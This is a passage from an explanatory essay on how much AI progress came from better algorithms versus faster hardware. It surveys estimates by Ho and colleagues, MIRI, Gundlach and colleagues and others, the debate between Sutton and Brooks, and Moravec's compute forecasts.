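Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined more than 100 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* According to a survey of such work in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), 30 to 43 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a million items, while many others had stagnated. The survey also describes a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that was much like the chess experiments on old computers. They ran 2019 logic programs on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved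 similar numbers of problems.

### Image recognition and the choice of target

AI Impacts noted in 2017 that machine learning had sped up since Grace's study. By then researchers were mostly using neural networks, which take a great deal of computing to train. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published image-recognition networks and measured how much computing it took to train each one to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. By 2019 the amount needed had fallen 44-fold. At Moravec's normal rate, computing would have become about 25 times cheaper in the same seven years.

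*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, explains that the apparent gain from better methods depends on the target. An old network can reach an easy target with a somewhat larger training run, so better methods seem to matter little. For a hard target, the old network may need an enormous amount of computing, and better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. Human-level intelligence was a very hard target for the methods of 1976, which is why McCarthy could doubt that even a billion times the computing power would be enough.

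In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, kept its original size, and trained it with modern techniques. It made 60 percent fewer errors. The network could have performed much better than anyone in 1989 knew how to make it, which supports McCarthy's view that researchers were not getting the most out of their machines.

### Estimates for language models

In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

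L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, and D is the amount of training text, measured in word-sized pieces called tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a constant percentage every year, then fitted those percentages to the models' scores.

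"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. From 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction, while the number of operations in training runs grew about a million-fold. Larger runs therefore contributed 58 percent of the growth in effective computing, the product of these two gains, on a logarithmic scale.

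Over ten years, Moore's law, under which chips double in power every two years, accounts for a factor of only 32 in that million-fold growth. Most of the remaining factor of about 30,000 must have come from companies buying far more chips, and chips better suited to neural networks. The companies were funding the kind of special effort that Moravec had stopped expecting.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, since Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving between any two of their models. They also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. One of the estimate's authors conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Whitfill's argument was "potentially quite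 a devastating rebuttal".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled another difficulty, that models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. Their formula predicts that a model of capability C will score

σ(α(C − D))

on a test of difficulty D. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability on that test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Models that took several tests link the easy ones to the hard ones. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65.

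To separate methods from computing, the researchers needed to know how much a model improves when only the computing changes. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with the same methods and data at four different sizes. Within a family, capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training operations. Among leading models, better methods added about 0.297 to capability each year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a yearly factor of

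e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Plausible estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The estimate was 20 for one LLaMA family but 4 and 5 for the others, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Based on the average, improving GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 through computing alone would take about 500 times as many operations, with estimates for the separate families ranging from about 200 to 6,000 times.

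Leading models gained 0.55 in capability each year, so better methods contributed slightly more than half of that gain. This is similar to Grace's results, but the estimate is uncertain, and the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, for how quickly later developers reach a level of performance already achieved. For each of a series of scores on a combined test index, the author measured how quickly the least training computation used to reach that score fell as new models appeared. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

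A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two notoriously inefficient models were inflating its estimate. When the author removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44× per year, and the critic withdrew the objection. But the estimates for individual scores still ranged from 2× to 30,000× per year, and the highest came from models released within a seven-month period.

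Catching up can also take less computation than leading because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training computation. The original had to be trained first, so MIRI's rate is a poor guide to how quickly the best models would improve if computers stopped getting faster.

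### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind these gains. They trained small transformers and replaced newer components with older ones. They also trained LSTMs, an earlier kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Together, all the improvements they tested made small-scale training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

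The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing. To reach a modest accuracy the LSTM needed about 8 times as many operations, and to reach a higher one it needed 29 times as many. The researchers extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated the following savings:

- 352-fold from changing LSTMs to transformers.
- 3.7-fold from a better rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, for balancing the size of the network against the amount of text.
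- 2.6-fold from everything else they tested.

Together these changes produce a saving of about 3,400-fold, and the two largest account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who first tried these changes on a small computer would have seen much less benefit. This supports the argument Moravec drew from his lost experiments.

For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, software improvements since 2012 reduced the computation needed by perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law. A PDP-10 would have needed more than 300 years to perform that many operations. The efficient PDP-10 program McCarthy had in mind may still be possible, but the methods that produced language models would have been almost useless on that machine.

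Gundlach and colleagues also showed that measured efficiency can grow without any new inventions. Suppose developers keep using the same improved transformer, which needs half as much computing as an ordinary one, and make their training runs larger every year. Efficiency does not grow when measured against the ordinary transformer, because the advantage stays at a factor of two, but it grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because that gap widens with scale. An estimate that attributes all of this growth to new ideas underestimates computing's contribution.

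These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI pointed out that an earlier version of the paper extended its trends across about five orders of magnitude. Someone might also find better ways to train large LSTMs, which few people have tried.

The experiments did not test improvements in training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared changes in the design and training of models since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with changes in the text used to train them. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of. By 2025, developers were training separate programs to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han credited most of the progress to better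 data, but thought it naive to conclude that work on the models had mattered much less.

If they are right, much of the progress that other researchers credit to better algorithms came from choosing better text for programs to learn from. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have called this adding knowledge, although people now choose the text instead of writing out the facts.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in computing needed | Range |
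|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on many tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Predicting text, compared with an LSTM | 2.1-fold | Depends on the comparison |
| Epoch AI | All training, as an informed guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

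Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. One is based on the number of operations in training, another on prices, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They measure different things, so they do not confirm one another.

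### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

New methods and larger computers usually arrived together, so researchers using a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem but cannot show whether anyone would have found the better methods on slower computers.

A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most algorithmic improvements would never have appeared if the price of computing had stayed the same. Researchers find methods by trial and error, and fewer of them would have paid for the trials. They would also have spent more time on small adjustments to save computing. A computer from 1994 is fast enough to run a modern chess program, but the program's developers tested their ideas on much faster machines.

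This could explain why Grace found software and hardware gains of similar size in several unrelated fields. If each new generation of computers lets people discover and use methods that were impractical before, software will tend to improve along with hardware, and hardware deserves some of the credit for better software. But people had to design the transformer, so they deserve some of the credit for using the power of faster machines. Because these gains needed both hardware and software, they can't be divided into a percentage for each.

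### The bitter lesson

Reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more and more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

He attributed this to researchers treating their computers as fixed. On a fixed machine, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. It always helps at first, but it makes the program more complicated and less able to benefit from a faster machine. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computing becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better.

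Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The chess and speech recognition examples fit his argument less neatly than he suggested, because Deep Blue and Harpy both relied partly on hand-built knowledge. Statistical programs took over speech recognition only after Harpy.

Like Moravec, Sutton relied on the falling price of computing, but he set no date for human-level machines and did not claim that hardware would be enough. People still had to invent methods that could use the added computing power. He disagreed with Lenat about what people should put into a program. He wrote that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the means of discovering them.

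Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that people were still building in knowledge, but in less obvious places. The image-recognition networks that Sutton admired were convolutional networks, whose designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making the network learn this would have taken far more computing. People also chose the structure of each network and labelled its training examples.

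Brooks gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and can recognise a colour in different kinds of light. The network had not learned to do this from tens of millions of pictures. Brooks thought that collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach the network this ability would take as much human work as building it in directly.

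Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford to train the largest networks, and that chips were improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. By the Nvidia prices and ratings given earlier, a dollar bought only about three times as many operations in 2025 as in 2017, so he was right that cheaper chips would not be enough. But companies kept paying the growing expense, which he had called unsustainable.

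The measurements support Sutton's view of which inventions last. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the most important changes were those that helped more as computing grew, while many careful adjustments added little. Developers have also widely adopted transformers for images, which have fewer assumptions about pictures built in than convolutional networks do. Brooks was right that the human work had moved. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

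### Running a program and finding it

Moravec's price forecasts gave dates for a computer that could *run* a program with human abilities. Finding such a program is a different job, and for a neural network most of the computing goes into that job. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine with the power of Moravec's 1998 brain estimate, 100 trillion operations per second, would need

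2 × 10²⁵ / 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds

or more than 6,000 years. Finishing in three months would take about 26,000 such machines, all working at full speed.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. Given enough memory, the same brain-sized machine could therefore generate nearly 300 tokens per second, but it would have needed about 95 years to train the model. By this standard, Moravec's million-dollar machine of 1986 would have been poorly suited to training such a model even if it had arrived on time.

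At Moravec's normal rate, a machine able to train GPT-4 in a year would become affordable 19 years after a machine as fast as a brain, for a buyer with the same budget. The AI companies did not wait, because they had much larger budgets. Moravec had argued that nobody would use an expensive supercomputer to imitate one inexpensive person. He overlooked that a company needs to train a model only once and can then run copies for millions of customers, which makes a very expensive training run worthwhile.

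A person also has to learn, and over 20 years a brain working at Moravec's rate would perform about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the total for GPT-4's training. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve the nervous system a child starts with, as well as the failed experiments that came before GPT-4. Brooks remarked that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs billions, so a better way of learning could greatly reduce the computation needed for the search.

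The division between finding and running has become less clear since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, this change is as beneficial as ten times as much initial training. It also requires much more computing each time someone uses the model.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

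Language models now perform well in programming, mathematics and many standardised exams. Developers also train them to use web browsers and build financial models in spreadsheets. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by about 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards on the combined scale in the Rosetta Stone paper. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, but a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, showed a similar change in 2024. They calculated that, if the trend continued, by October 2028 models would complete tasks that take people about 17 weeks.

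Researchers still disagree about how close this is to human ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observed that companies were spending heavily to teach models one skill after another. He argued that this would make no sense if the models were about to learn jobs from experience, as people do. Expert systems had a similar problem, because someone had to supply the knowledge for every new subject.

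Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks larger training runs are no longer the main way forward. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. McCarthy would have welcomed the emphasis on new ideas, though Sutskever's second age of research begins with far more computing power than McCarthy thought necessary.

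Other researchers expect AI systems to find the missing ideas themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considered the objection that automating each job would require millions of recorded examples of people doing it, which could take decades to collect. The paper concluded that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

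A shortage of computing power might be harder to overcome. If the most valuable methods show their advantage only in very large experiments, automated researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for those experiments to run. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but considers the evidence shaky, because it comes mainly from small networks and because automated researchers might find ways around the limit.
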